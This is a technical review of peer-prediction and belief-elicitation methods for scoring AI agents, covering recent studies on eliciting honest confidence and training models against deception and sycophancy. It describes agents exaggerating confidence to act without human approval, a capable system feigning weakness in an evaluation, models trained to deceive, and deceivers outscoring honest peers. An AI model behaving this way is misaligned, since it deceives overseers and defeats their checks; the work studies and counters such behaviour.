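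Large penalties can also make the score's effect negligible. Suppose three samples score 1, 7/9 and 1, and normalising puts the honest and false reports about 2.1 apart. If a fourth sample breaks a prohibition and gets −1,000, that gap shrinks to about 0.0005. Developers who train this way would do better to enforce prohibitions with permissions. Normalising also fails when every sample contains the same report, because all the rewards are then equal and the model learns nothing. Training would therefore not change a reviewer that always says "fine".

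The other part of the peer reward, which subtracts the agent's private payoff, is also doubtful. If an AI system's preferences are whatever its training reinforced, training on the peer reward would change the preference the designer is trying to cancel. In the basic code review, every reviewer values approving at 1, so the reward subtracts 1 for each approval. This penalizes approving, and after enough training the reviewer may no longer value it at all.

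If the designer keeps subtracting 1, the reviewers now have a reason to avoid approving. At a score scale Λ of 1, an H reviewer with an honest colleague expects 5/9 − 2/3 = −0.11 from honesty, because it must approve two times in three, and 0.33 from claiming to have found a flaw. Any positive Λ was enough before training changed the reviewer's preferences, but now Λ must be at least 3. Subtracting a payoff makes more sense for a model that has finished training and reads about its rewards in a prompt, because its preferences are more likely to stay the same, but the designer still has to measure them first.

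### When paying for a belief changes what the agent does

Asking agents for forecasts about their own work can make the work worse. Pęski and Stewart (2025), in *Non-Distortionary Belief Elicitation*, give the example of someone who answers a multiple-choice question and then states how likely her answer is to be right. Suppose she gives options A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 and 0. She gets 1 point for a correct answer, plus a quadratic score for her stated confidence. If she picks A, she expects 0.4 for the answer and 0.52 for her confidence, a total of 0.92. She does better by picking D, which she knows is wrong, because she then gets a perfect 1 for her confidence. A coding agent with the same incentives could submit code it knows is broken, then confidently forecast that the reviewer will reject it.

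A different payment rule fixes this example. She states her confidence r, and the researcher draws a number x at random between 0 and 1. If r is above x, she wins a prize if her answer is right. Otherwise, she wins the prize with probability x. If her true confidence is p, her chance of winning is rp + (1 − r²)/2, which is highest at (1 + p²)/2, when r = p. She now has a 58% chance of winning with A and a 50% chance with D. This rule rewards her only for being sure that she is right, whereas the quadratic score also rewarded her for being sure that she was wrong.

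Pęski and Stewart show that such a rule exists whenever the question is *aligned* with the task, meaning that the quantity she forecasts equals her payoff from the task plus something that doesn't depend on her action, though the researcher may rescale and shift it separately for each action. A question about expected regret, which is how much worse she expects to do than she would with the best possible choice, is always aligned. On a test with many questions, a researcher can ask how much she expects to improve from the first half to the second, but asking for the chance that her score exceeds a cutoff risks distorted answers. These limits apply when the researcher asks for a single number that depends on her action.

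Chen, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *How to Ask for Belief Statistics without Distortion?*, get around them with a *counterfactual scoring rule*. The agent gives a forecast for every action it could have taken, and its score is the sum of the quadratic scores for all the forecasts. Since the total is the same whichever action the agent took, the agent can't improve it by acting badly, and even a small extra reward for the task makes the best action strictly better than the others.

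This is practical when there are few actions. A reviewer that can merge, run a trial or withhold approval would make three forecasts. The designer must also be able to work out what would have happened under the two actions the reviewer didn't take. If there are many actions but few possible states of the world, the designer can ask for the agent's whole belief instead. An agent that writes code has a vast number of possible actions, but Chen and colleagues show that a smaller set of questions is enough if combining their answers gives the answers for all the other actions.

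A forecast of a colleague's report doesn't distort actions in this way if the colleague can't see what the agent does. But the peer score has a related problem, because the reports also determine what the agents may do. In *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) study an agent that states its confidence, acts without human approval if that stated confidence is high enough, and gains from acting. They prove that rewarding accurate confidence isn't enough to keep such an agent honest. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and the agent's true confidence is 0.7. Claiming 0.9 lowers its expected accuracy reward by only (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04 times the weight on accuracy, so it exaggerates whenever acting is worth more than that.

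Lovén and colleagues also find that, under certain conditions, a sharp threshold of this kind is the best rule for the overseer, so the problem can arise even when the rule is well chosen. Their experiment covered 540 configurations and supported all five of their predictions, and they repeated it on two more families of open-weight models. They propose two remedies, commitment and role separation, which both preserve the agent's usefulness and honest confidence but take away some of its autonomy. In the code review, separating the roles could mean that the reviewer that states its confidence gains nothing from a merge.

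### Coupled rewards, which ask for no beliefs

If the designer can't trust the table of beliefs or make the score large enough, it may be able to do without reports by using the coupled rewards of Bergemann and colleagues. These penalize two agents with opposite biases for the gap between their actions. An agent with bias b loses the squared distance between its action and θ + b, where θ is the right action. The designer loses the squared distances of both actions from θ. It doesn't know θ or the biases, only a curve that gives the second bias as a function of the first.

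Suppose the second bias is always −1.5 times the first, and the actual biases are 0.4 and −0.6. Without fines, the agents choose θ + 0.4 and θ − 0.6, so the designer loses 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. A number η sets the gap that remains between their choices in equilibrium. At η = 0.1, the general formula gives a fine of 3.5 times the squared gap for the first agent and 5.5 times for the second. The only equilibrium is then θ + 0.05 and θ − 0.05, and the designer loses 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005.

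We can check this for each agent. At θ + 0.05, the first agent is 0.35 below the action it wants, so moving up slightly reduces its private loss at a rate of 2 × 0.35 = 0.7. But the gap is 0.1, so moving up also increases its fine at a rate of 2 × 3.5 × 0.1 = 0.7, which cancels the reduction. For the second agent, the rates are 2 × 0.55 and 2 × 5.5 × 0.1, which both equal 1.1.

The scheme works because the biases can be inferred from the gap. In equilibrium, the gap divided by η equals the difference between the two biases, here −1, and only one point on the curve has that difference. The fines can therefore correct each agent's bias without anyone reporting it. A smaller η brings both actions closer to θ. Bergemann and colleagues prove that the designer can make its average loss arbitrarily small in this way for any continuous, downward-sloping curve that passes through zero.

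Coupled rewards also suit a designer with a limited budget. In equilibrium, the two agents pay fines of only 0.035 and 0.055. If each fine were capped at 0.36, neither agent would have a reason to depart from this equilibrium, but the cap would create a second equilibrium in which both agents ignore the fines and do what they want. Raising the cap above about 0.78 removes the second equilibrium.

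Both the designer and the agents need to know the curve, since each agent uses it to infer the other's bias. If the curve is wrong and the agents learn each other's true biases, the scheme in this example leaves both with an error of about 0.6 times the first bias plus 0.4 times the second, however small η is. That sum is zero when the biases lie on the assumed curve. If the true biases are 0.4 and −0.4, it is 0.08, and the designer loses 0.016, still far less than the 0.32 it would lose without the fines. But if both biases are 0.4, as could easily happen with two copies of one model, the agents choose the same action, pay no fine, and leave the designer no better off.

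The scheme also assumes that the designer knows how much each agent dislikes missing its preferred action, in the same units as the fine, so training that normalises rewards is a problem here too. Both agents have to know θ, and their actions have to be numbers the designer can compare, such as the size of a trade or a spending limit, rather than verdicts like "fine" or "faulty". Bergemann and colleagues leave open how to couple rewards when the biases don't lie on a known curve.

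## Testing whether language models hold beliefs that can be scored

A language model will give a probability when asked, but the number may be unrelated to anything else the model does. Peer scoring assumes that an agent has a belief about its colleague, that this belief depends on what the agent has seen, and that the agent makes whichever report earns the highest expected score given that belief. A designer can test these assumptions on tasks whose answers are already known before rewarding agents for their reports.

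| Step | What failure looks like | What it breaks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Ask for first- and second-order beliefs | The agent gives the same answers whatever it has seen | The separation condition |
| 2. Compare the answers with what peers really report | The forecasts are far off, or vary from run to run | The designer's table of beliefs |
| 3. Check that the answers fit together | Answers to related questions contradict one another | The use of a single distribution to describe a type |
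| 4. Check that actions follow from stated beliefs | Actions ignore the beliefs, or reflect information that the beliefs leave out | The assumption that an agent makes the report with the highest expected reward |
| 5. Check that asking doesn't change behaviour | Agents act differently after a question about their beliefs | The private payoffs that the designer measured beforehand |

### Asking for beliefs and comparing them with the facts

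To recreate the two-agent example, the designer could collect a set of changes to a program, half of them sound and half with one planted flaw. Each reviewer gets the results of different tests, and the flaw shows up in only one set of results. If the designer explains all this to the reviewers, Bayes' rule gives the right answer to each question:

| Question | Reviewer found nothing (H) | Reviewer found the flaw (L) |
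| --- | --- | --- |
| How likely is the code to be sound? | 2/3 | 0 |
| How likely is your colleague to say "fine"? | 2/3 | 1 |
| What probability will your colleague give to the code being sound, on average? | 4/9 | 2/3 |

The 4/9 comes from a 2/3 chance that the colleague also found nothing and will say 2/3, and a 1/3 chance that it found the flaw and will say 0. The designer should ask each question several times, each in a fresh conversation, so that one answer can't influence the next.

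A reviewer that always gives its colleague a 3/4 chance of saying "fine", whatever it found, fails the first step. A reviewer that says 0.75 every time it finds nothing, when the correct answer is 2/3, and 1 every time it finds the flaw is wrong but still usable, because the proof requires only that the designer know what each type believes. Listing 0.75 instead of 2/3 lowers the belief gap δ from 0.222 to 0.125. With a stakes bound of 1, the score scale Λ must then rise from 4.5 to 8. Errors that vary from run to run are harder to handle, because the designer can't list them in a table.

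Small models do badly at this. In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) tested three open-weight models with 12 to 14 billion parameters on five games with hidden information, including two kinds of poker. After each move, they used a separate prompt to ask the model what it believed the opponent was hiding. They compared its answer with the belief that Bayes' rule gives if the opponent plays an equilibrium strategy, measuring the difference as the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one belief into the other.

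The models' beliefs were an average distance of 0.250 to 0.288 from the equilibrium belief, depending on the model. This was better than treating every possibility as equally likely, which would have given a distance of about 0.34, but worse than never updating the starting belief during the game, which would have given 0.17 to 0.23.

The benchmark is slightly too strict, because it is exactly right for only one of the four opponents. A model that correctly judged an opponent who always bets could still lose marks. Also, none of the three models was a reasoning model. Still, errors of this size would matter in the code review, where an H reviewer starts inventing flaws once it overestimates the chance that its colleague is H by more than 1/6.

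Stronger models seem to do better. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) asked models in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* about an opponent's strategy, an opponent's hidden card, and the secret word and hidden role in a party game called The Chameleon. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reason before answering, stated much more accurate beliefs than the other models in almost every task. Newer models have since overtaken both, so a designer would have to rerun the tests on the models they plan to use. Neither study included a question about what another player believed, which is the subject of the third question in the code review.

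### Checking that the answers fit together

An H reviewer that gives its colleague a 2/3 chance of having found nothing should also give the code a 2/3 chance of being sound, because in this exercise the code is sound exactly when both reviewers found nothing. If it gives the code a 0.9 chance instead, its two answers contradict each other. The designer then can't describe the reviewer's type with one distribution, because the reviewer's belief depends on which question the designer asks.

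*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models' probability estimates for medical cases were consistent with one another. The models were DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 with both high and minimal reasoning. Each model estimated the probability that a patient had a condition. It then estimated that probability for patients with and without another attribute, and the probability that the patient had the attribute. The average of the with and without estimates, weighted by the probability of the attribute, should equal the original estimate. The models were typically much less consistent than a simple statistical predictor, and none was reliably the best.

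This failure may not matter much if the mechanism uses only one question. Yamin and colleagues point out that an agent can sincerely hold inconsistent beliefs. For a score based on a single forecast, the forecast needs to be stable and the agent needs to act on it.

Beliefs should also change correctly as evidence comes in. Sobotka and colleagues compared models' updates with those that Bayes' rule requires. In repeated games, the models followed Bayes' rule less closely as play went on, and the open-weight models increasingly underreacted to new evidence. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also got worse, but more slowly. Designers whose agents work through long sessions should therefore test the agents' beliefs late in a session as well as at the start.

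### Checking that actions follow from beliefs

The proof shows that lying lowers an agent's expected reward. This deters lying only if the agent's choices respond to expected reward, so the designer has to examine the agent's actions as well as its statements.

Yamin and colleagues asked the model for the probability of the condition in one conversation and for a decision in another, where it could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. They then applied two tests, neither of which requires knowing the model's preferences. In the first, once we know the stated probability, also knowing the decision should not help us predict whether the condition is present.

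Suppose a reviewer states a 2/3 chance that the code is sound for each of 90 changes, and 60 of them are sound. If it approves 55 of the sound changes and only 10 of the faulty ones, its approvals contain information that its stated belief leaves out. About 85% of the 65 changes it approved are sound. If its real belief when it approves is also 85%, then it gives its colleague an 85% chance of having found nothing. That is above the 5/6 threshold at which an H reviewer does better by inventing a flaw, even though its stated belief of 2/3 matches the designer's table.

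All 16 combinations of model and medical task failed this test, but the failures were small for the stronger models. Adding the action to the stated belief reduced the error in predicting the diagnosis by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout and about 5% for both DeepSeek R1 and GPT-5 with high reasoning.

In the second test, the model should shift steadily toward actions that suit a patient who has the condition as the stated probability rises. Nine of the 16 combinations clearly passed, six were borderline, and one (Llama on children with fever) failed. Yamin and colleagues prove that an agent passes both tests exactly when its behaviour can't be distinguished from that of a nearly rational agent who holds the stated belief. They warn that a sophisticated agent could pass while deliberately misreporting. The tests can therefore rule out a model for peer scoring but can't show that a model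 is sincere.

Sobotka and colleagues also found signs that models have information they don't state. They trained simple linear predictors to read hidden facts about the game from the internal activity of three open-weight models (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B). In four of five tasks, the predictors were more accurate than the beliefs the models stated. Yamin and colleagues object that such predictors learn from the right answers, so it is hard to say whether the resulting belief is the model's own. Sobotka and colleagues partly answer this objection by training the same kind of predictor on the information in the prompt instead. It stayed near chance on the game's equilibrium and the opponent's type, so the models must have computed some of this information themselves.

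The open-weight models made poor use of this information. In about 95% of the repeated games, the model would have had a higher expected payoff if it had chosen the best action for the belief read from its activity. Llama also favoured actions labelled "A", a bias that mostly disappeared in the reasoning models. A designer should swap the labels on the possible reports to check for such bias.

By acting on its own stated belief, GPT-5.4 mini would have raised its expected payoff in only 8.5% of games with two actions, but in 28.1% of games with three. The increase is worrying because AI agents that write and run code have far more than three options.

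Kingston and colleagues found only a weak link between small models' stated beliefs and their moves. They counted how often a model's move was a best response to its own stated belief, and compared this with how often a random move would be. Where the model's moves responded to the situation at all, the Qwen model beat chance by 19 percentage points and the Mistral model by 17, while the OLMo model did slightly worse than chance. The prompts for beliefs and moves described the opponent differently, which could explain some of the mismatch.

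Reasoning can make a model's actions fit its beliefs better without improving the beliefs themselves. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 3,194 decisions by gpt-oss-20b as it moved through a grid with walls, a key and a locked door. They estimated its beliefs from its internal activity and its preferences from its choices, then measured how much value it lost by not taking the best action given both. Reasoning cut the average loss from 0.467 to 0.268, even though the model's position became harder to read from its internal activity.

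They also asked the model about its surroundings at points during its reasoning. Of 682 changes in its preferred action, only 14 came with a change in whether its answers were correct. In three cases they describe, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into it anyway. A reviewer with the same problem could predict its colleague's report perfectly and still make the wrong report itself.

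The designer can test the peer score directly by telling a reviewer how likely its colleague is to report L and asking it to choose the report with the higher expected score. In the two-agent example, the reviewer should switch from L to H when that chance passes 1/6. If it doesn't, it has misunderstood the score.

### Checking that asking does not change behaviour

Yamin and colleagues note that asking people for their beliefs can change what they do next, so they asked language models for beliefs and actions in separate conversations. But in the mechanism of Bergemann and colleagues, the agent reports first and acts afterwards, so the designer needs to know what happens when the agent does both in the same conversation.

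The designer can test whether asking for beliefs changes the reviewers' behaviour by asking on a random half of the tasks and comparing how often reviewers approve the code in each half. Reliably detecting a difference of five percentage points would take about 1,600 tasks in each half if reviewers approve roughly half the changes. If asking does change behaviour, the designer's estimates of private payoffs may be wrong if they came from reviewers that weren't asked. The designer would then subtract the wrong amount from the reward and might set Λ too low.

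None of these studies ran this comparison, but two suggest it is worth running. Okcu and colleagues stopped the model partway through its reasoning and added a sentence claiming that its second choice was correct. This changed the model's preferred action every time when the model had been less than 70% sure, and 62.5% of the time when it had been at least 95% sure. A neutral sentence changed it 9.6% of the time. Sobotka and colleagues found that writing a model's decoded belief into its prompt changed its actions a lot without reliably improving its payoffs. A stated belief that stays in the conversation could also change the model's actions.

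Telling a model that its answer will be scored might also change the belief it states. When Yamin and colleagues told models that they would score answers by squared error, the answers from GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 changed about as much as when the researchers repeated the original question. Llama's answers changed considerably more.

### Telling models to think about each other

*Engineering Simplicity* found that telling agents to think harder about one another, which a designer might try in order to improve poor forecasts, made four models perform worse on two tasks. In the first, bidders in an auction do best to bid exactly what the item is worth to them. In the second, students do best to rank schools in their true order of preference.

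| Added prompt | Average bid minus value | School pairs ranked in the wrong order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | −$2.67 | 4.2% |
| What will the others do? | −$3.04 | 5.1% |
| What do the others think you will do? | −$3.47 | 9.1% |

These results are weak evidence against peer scoring, because the best choice in both tasks is the same whatever anyone else does, while the best report under a peer score depends on the colleague. Thinking about the colleague could therefore help under peer scoring.

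The harm also varied by model. Gemma 3 27B's ranking error rose from 2.6% to 14.3% with the second-order prompt, while Gemini 2.0 Flash improved slightly. The average size of the bidding error, regardless of direction, rose from $3.16 to $3.87 with the second-order prompt and to $3.93 with the first-order prompt. Only the first-order prompt's increase was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. A third prompt lowered the error to $2.13. It stated that rational bidders would all converge and did not ask for a forecast.

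The other two models were GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. All four models are old, and the researchers chose them partly because the models still made mistakes. An appendix covers GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose bids were off by only $0.03 on average. It gives no results for the belief prompts on these models, so we don't know whether thinking about others would make their bids worse.

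The appendix describes a different failure, in which Claude Sonnet 5 went from bidding perfectly to missing by $8.70 on average when the researchers reworded the auction's rules without changing them. In many cases it had correctly worked out the best strategy for a different kind of auction. The rewording did not affect the two GPT-5 models. A peer score is harder to explain than an auction, so a designer should test several descriptions of the score.

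Explaining why honesty is safe may work better than asking for more reasoning. In the school task, adding two sentences to explain that a rejection only moves a student on to the next choice cut the error from 4.2% to 0.2%. For a peer score, the designer could truthfully say only that honesty earns the best score if the colleague is honest too.

### Agents that reason only a few levels deep

Real agents can't follow an infinite series of beliefs about beliefs, and they may be wrong about the game they are playing. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) models such agents with influence diagrams, graphs that link chance events, decisions and payoffs. Each agent has its own diagram of the situation and beliefs about the other agents' diagrams, and the agents don't need a common prior.

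In one example, a human evaluates an AI system. The human can already see how capable the system is, and wants to deploy it only if it demonstrates its capabilities honestly. The system wrongly thinks that the human has to rely on its demonstration and wants to deploy only weak systems. A highly capable system therefore pretends to be weak, and the human refuses to deploy it. This outcome isn't an equilibrium of the real game or of the game the system thinks it is playing, so a designer who looked only at equilibria would not predict it.

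Foxabbott and colleagues therefore also define a version with a finite number of levels. They work out the best response at the deepest level, then move up one level at a time until they reach the real agents.

To apply this method to the two reviewers, suppose that a reviewer at the deepest level says "fine" to everything. A reviewer that expects this from its colleague does best by always reporting L. One level up, a reviewer that expects its colleague always to report L does best by always reporting H. Each further level reverses the answer, so the reviewer is never honest, however deeply it reasons.

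If the deepest-level reviewer never invents flaws and reports more than half of those it finds, the best response is honesty. Honesty is also the best response to honesty, so the same holds at every level. What a reviewer assumes about an unthinking colleague can therefore matter more than how many levels of reasoning it can handle. The designer can learn this assumption by asking each reviewer what a colleague would report if it gave no thought to the score.

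### What matters when the score is a training reward

Training on a peer score can change a model's behaviour even if the model forecasts nothing. If its colleague is honest, an H reviewer earns more on average by telling the truth than by inventing a flaw, whatever it believes about the colleague, and training reinforces the report that earns more. The designer should therefore fill in the table of beliefs with how often colleagues make each report, instead of what the models say they expect. Inaccurate forecasts, contradictory answers and weak second-order reasoning then do little harm.

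Colleagues' reports still have to depend on what the colleagues find. If a reviewer's colleague always says "fine", training will reward the reviewer for always reporting L.

The reviewer's reports also have to vary, or training will have nothing to compare. Kingston and colleagues found that the model's moves never depended on the situation in 10 of the 38 combinations of model, game and opponent where an equilibrium player would adapt. This was partly because they always took the model's most likely answer. When they added a little randomness, the number of combinations with unvarying moves fell from 16 to 5, out of all 46 they could assess. The problem should be less severe in training, which normally samples answers at random.

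Asking for reports can still cause problems, because a reviewer that learned to withhold approval after reporting a flaw might behave differently in a job where nobody asks for a report. And if a developer describes a new score in a prompt and expects the trained model to adapt without further training, the model will have to work out what its colleague is likely to report. The developer would then need to test the model's beliefs after all.

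## Results of judging and training language models by peer scores

Only one of the three main experiments with peer scores has the scored models make forecasts. The other two use a separate model for forecasting or do without forecasts. All three reward honest answers to factual questions. The researchers don't use the correct answers to compute the reward, only to check whether the reward worked.

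### Letting a small model make the forecast

Qiu and colleagues adapt Schoenebeck and Yu's design, with language models as the source, the target and the expert. The source earns

ln P(target's answer, given the source's answer) − ln P(target's answer),

where both probabilities are the expert's. The source does well if its answer makes the target's answer easier to predict. Each participant plays both roles with every other participant, and its total score is the sum over all its turns as source.

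Qiu and colleagues get the probabilities by showing the expert three earlier questions with both participants' answers, followed by the new question. They measure how likely the expert is to write the target's answer word for word. The answers include the model's reasoning and are typically 300–1,000 words long.

In slides about the project, Qiu and colleagues explain why they don't ask the participants to forecast one another. If each participant earned points for predicting the other and for being hard to predict, it could forecast honestly but answer the question at random.

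Suppose the expert in the two-agent example knows how often each combination of reports occurs. Before hearing from the source, the expert gives the target a 3/4 chance of reporting H (found nothing). This falls to 2/3 if the source reports H and rises to 1 if the source reports L (found the flaw). A source that found the flaw knows the target will report H, so it scores ln(4/3) = 0.29 by being honest and ln(8/9) = −0.12 by hiding the flaw. A source that found nothing scores about 0.02 on average by being honest. If it invents a flaw, it risks an infinite loss, because the target may report L, to which the expert now gives a probability of 0.

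The first theorem in the paper assumes that participants and experts share a prior. Honesty is then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives a participant a higher average score. This is because a participant's average score against each target is the mutual information between its answer and the target's, and neither can increase that by garbling what it knows. The theorem is stated for experts too, but the proof doesn't cover them and that part seems to be false. If every participant always gave the same answer, an expert could predict it perfectly and would score better than when participants are honest. This didn't affect the experiments, where the experts were fixed models, but it could matter if a developer trained the experts too.

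The second theorem allows priors to differ, as long as they are independent draws from one population. It requires a limit I₀ on how strongly one participant's answer can bear on another's, and a limit L₀ on how far two agents can disagree about the chance of an answer, both on a logarithmic scale. Suppose there are |A| possible answers, and the numbers of participants and experts are both at least

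16(I₀ + L₀)/ε × ln[(I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ].

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, no agent can gain more than ε on average by being the only one to lie. Roughly, a lie that exploits one expert's unusual beliefs gains an agent little when many experts share the scoring.

The pools of participants and experts have to be very large. With four possible answers, I₀ + L₀ = 2, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 1,470 of each. Even then, an ε of 0.1 is not very strict, since honest reviewers in the two-agent example earn only 0.085 on average. The main training experiment had four participants and one expert, so the theorem does little to explain why it worked.

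### Repairing a model trained to deceive

For that experiment, Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions in 85 subjects, including maths and law, and rewrote them to require free-form answers. They first trained Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then tried to undo the damage using peer scores.

The participants were four copies of Llama 3.1 8B, one of them instructed to deceive. The only expert was SmolLM-135M, about a sixtieth their size. Qiu and colleagues trained the damaged model on 120,000 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair.

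This restored most of the lost accuracy. It also worked better than having a language model grade the answers directly, even when the grader was Mistral 7B, about fifty times as large as the expert.

However, the deceptive participant was always outnumbered three to one, so this experiment doesn't show what would happen if most participants deceived. The training also repaired a model that had been taught to deceive, but it didn't make an ordinary Llama model noticeably more accurate.

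### Why a weaker expert can do better

Qiu and colleagues also tested whether peer scores could distinguish honest answers from deceptive ones without any training. They instructed copies of the same model to answer either honestly or deceptively, then measured how well the scores predicted which instructions each copy had received. The participants had 2, 8 or 27 billion parameters, and the experts had between 135 million and 7 billion.

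Peer scores identified deception better as the participants grew larger relative to the expert, and still worked when the participants were over 100 times its size. Direct grading did worse than guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the size of the grader.

Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a juror. A capable juror can work out most of the answer alone, so the witness's honesty matters little. A weak juror has to rely on the witness, so an honest witness helps a lot and a dishonest one does a lot of harm. They found the same trend when participants came from different model families, and with MisleadLM, a model that had learned to mislead people during ordinary training on human feedback.

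The trend isn't perfectly regular. In another test, Qiu and colleagues counted how often the honest copy of a model outscored the deceptive one. With Qwen2.5 7B as the participant, this happened on 80% of questions with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert, 74% with Qwen2.5 7B itself as the expert, 67% with Mistral 7B, and only 44% with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, which is below chance. Choosing the smallest available expert is therefore not always safe. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several experts on a small set of questions with known answers.

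### When the scores mislead

Detecting deception is easier than detecting mistakes. Qiu and colleagues measured how well each method's scores correlated with whether an answer was correct, using participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters:

| Size of expert or grader | Correlation of peer score with correctness | Correlation of direct grade with correctness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
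| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues point out that such correlations tend to be low because an answer is either right or wrong while the score varies continuously, but this doesn't explain the negative correlations with the two largest experts. Perhaps a strong expert can already predict the correct answers and mostly needs help predicting other participants' mistakes, in which case a source that makes the same mistakes would be the most helpful. The best direct grader outperformed the best peer score, so a developer with a capable grader and no reason to fear deception would do better to use the grader.

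The results also depended on the subject. Qiu and colleagues compared average scores with average accuracy in each subject area and found a correlation of about 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. They suggest the reason may be that agents' priors differ less in scientific subjects. The scores tracked accuracy poorly in some of the areas where a designer would find answers hardest to check.

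Another test varied how many of four participants were deceptive. With Mistral 7B as the expert, a single deceiver scored worse than the honest participants, but two or three deceivers scored better. This fits the theory, which predicts only that honesty is best when the others are honest. It is also a mild form of collusion, since the deceivers shared the same instructions but made no agreement.

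With SmolLM-360M as the expert, honest participants still scored higher when half the group was deceptive, but results were mixed when three of the four were. Qiu and colleagues also compared how one participant would score for honesty and for deception if the others' answers stayed the same. Overall, honesty scored higher with this expert, however many of the others were deceptive. This second comparison matters more for training because a model learns from the difference in score between its own possible answers. The paper leaves protection against collusion an open problem.

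### Training a model to resist pressure from users

The same reward can be used on many answers from a single model. Mytsyk and colleagues did this to reduce *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to change its answer to suit the user's opinion. They sampled 64 responses to each question, each with an answer of "true" or "false" and a forecast of how common "true" would be. They scored the responses with the Bayesian Truth Serum, giving equal weight to its surprise score, which rewards answers that are more common than forecast, and its forecast score, which rewards accurate forecasts.

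They prove three results about this reward, treating each response as an agent with its own evidence about what the model believes:

- If the other responses are honest, a response does best to forecast its true belief, whatever the size of the group.
- In a large enough group, a response that follows the user earns less on average than an honest one, even if some of the others are also sycophantic.
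- In the limit of a very large group, no shared rule for choosing answers gives a higher average surprise score than honesty. Reversing every answer does equally well.

These results compare rewards. They don't show that training will actually make a model less sycophantic, as Mytsyk and colleagues acknowledge.

To test that, they wrote 1,000 true-or-false questions, each paired with a user's opinion meant to sway the model's answer. They trained SmolLM3-3B on 800 questions and held back 100 for the final test. The model answered each test question with and without the user's opinion. Its answer changed 23% of the time before training and 4% of the time after. Its accuracy with the opinion included rose from 80% to 93%, while its accuracy without it fell by two points.

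The test was small, so a fall of 19 points means only about 19 questions. Mytsyk and colleagues also trained each version only once. The reward worked less well on some other models. It made Phi-3 change its answers less often, but the researchers had to use the correct answers to choose a version from before training collapsed. It made little difference on Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B when they gave only an answer. In a separate test with five rounds of pressure, all five models held their position longer on average, though only three of the improvements were statistically significant.

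Training on synthetic examples with known answers reduced the rate of answer changes to 1% and used about one-eightieth of the computation that training with the peer reward did. The peer reward is therefore useful mainly when a developer lacks correct answers. Even then, it reinforces the model's existing beliefs, so it could preserve an error that the model makes consistently.

### Whether the forecasts do the work

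Mytsyk and colleagues also trained the model with parts of the reward removed and with other rewards. The table shows the changes, in percentage points, when the model gave only an answer.

| Reward | Answers changed under pressure | Accuracy under pressure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full Bayesian Truth Serum | −19 | +13 |
| Surprise score only | +24 | −29 |
| Forecast score only | −14 | +11 |
| Matching the correct answer | −18 | +17 |
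| Peer Truth Serum | −15 | +14 |
| Robust Bayesian Truth Serum | +11 | −13 |
| Robust version with a fixed budget | 0 | −5 |

Removing the forecast score eliminated the benefit because the surprise score depends on accurate forecasts. Suppose 60 of the 64 responses agree with the user, but all 64 forecast that only half will. Each response that agrees earns ln(0.9375/0.5) = 0.63, and each that disagrees earns ln(0.0625/0.5) = −2.08. Training would then push the model further toward agreement. If the forecasts rose to 94%, both kinds of response would earn about zero. The forecast score pushes the forecasts toward that level. Without it, the model ended up giving the same answer to everything.

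The model may not need to think about other responses, since Peer Truth Serum worked about as well without forecasts. It rewards a response for matching another response, and rewards it more if the answer has been rare in the past. It uses the designer's record of past answers in place of forecasts. Robust Bayesian Truth Serum does use forecasts and has a stronger guarantee for small groups, but neither version of it produced a significant improvement.

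So asking about others was neither necessary nor enough. Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that what matters is rewarding rarer answers more, which both Peer Truth Serum and the original Bayesian Truth Serum do. They note that noise could also explain the difference, because the robust versions score each response against only one or two others, while the original uses all 64.

The result for the forecast score alone is hard to reconcile with this conjecture, because that score doesn't directly reward any answer, including rare ones, yet it still cut changes of answer by 14 points. Mytsyk and colleagues suggest that telling the model in the prompt that surprisingly common answers would earn a reward may have had its own effect. They also suggest that responses that give the majority answer may also contain better forecasts. If so, rewarding forecasts would indirectly reinforce the majority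 answer, which would help here because the model was already right 80% of the time under pressure. Testing a plain majority-vote reward would help to separate these explanations, but they didn't do so.

The prompt also asked what percentage of *people* would answer "true", but the reward compared the forecast with the model's own 64 responses, so the forecasts were not quite beliefs about the other responses. Mytsyk and colleagues treated one set of answers as a stand-in for the other and didn't check how closely they matched. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a peer reward can change a model's answers, but weak evidence that the model reasons about its peers.

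### Scoring several models without forecasts

In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), one model answers a question and three others judge whether the answer is correct. The method uses no forecasts. Each judge's reward is the sum of its scores against the other two judges, calculated with Kong's determinant score. A majority vote decides the final verdict.

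The three judges were Qwen2.5 7B and two DeepSeek models, and a copy of Qwen2.5 7B wrote the answers. Each model had about 7 billion parameters. For ten rounds with eight tasks, Chen and colleagues adjusted the probabilities of each judge's verdicts to raise that judge's score, without retraining any of the models.

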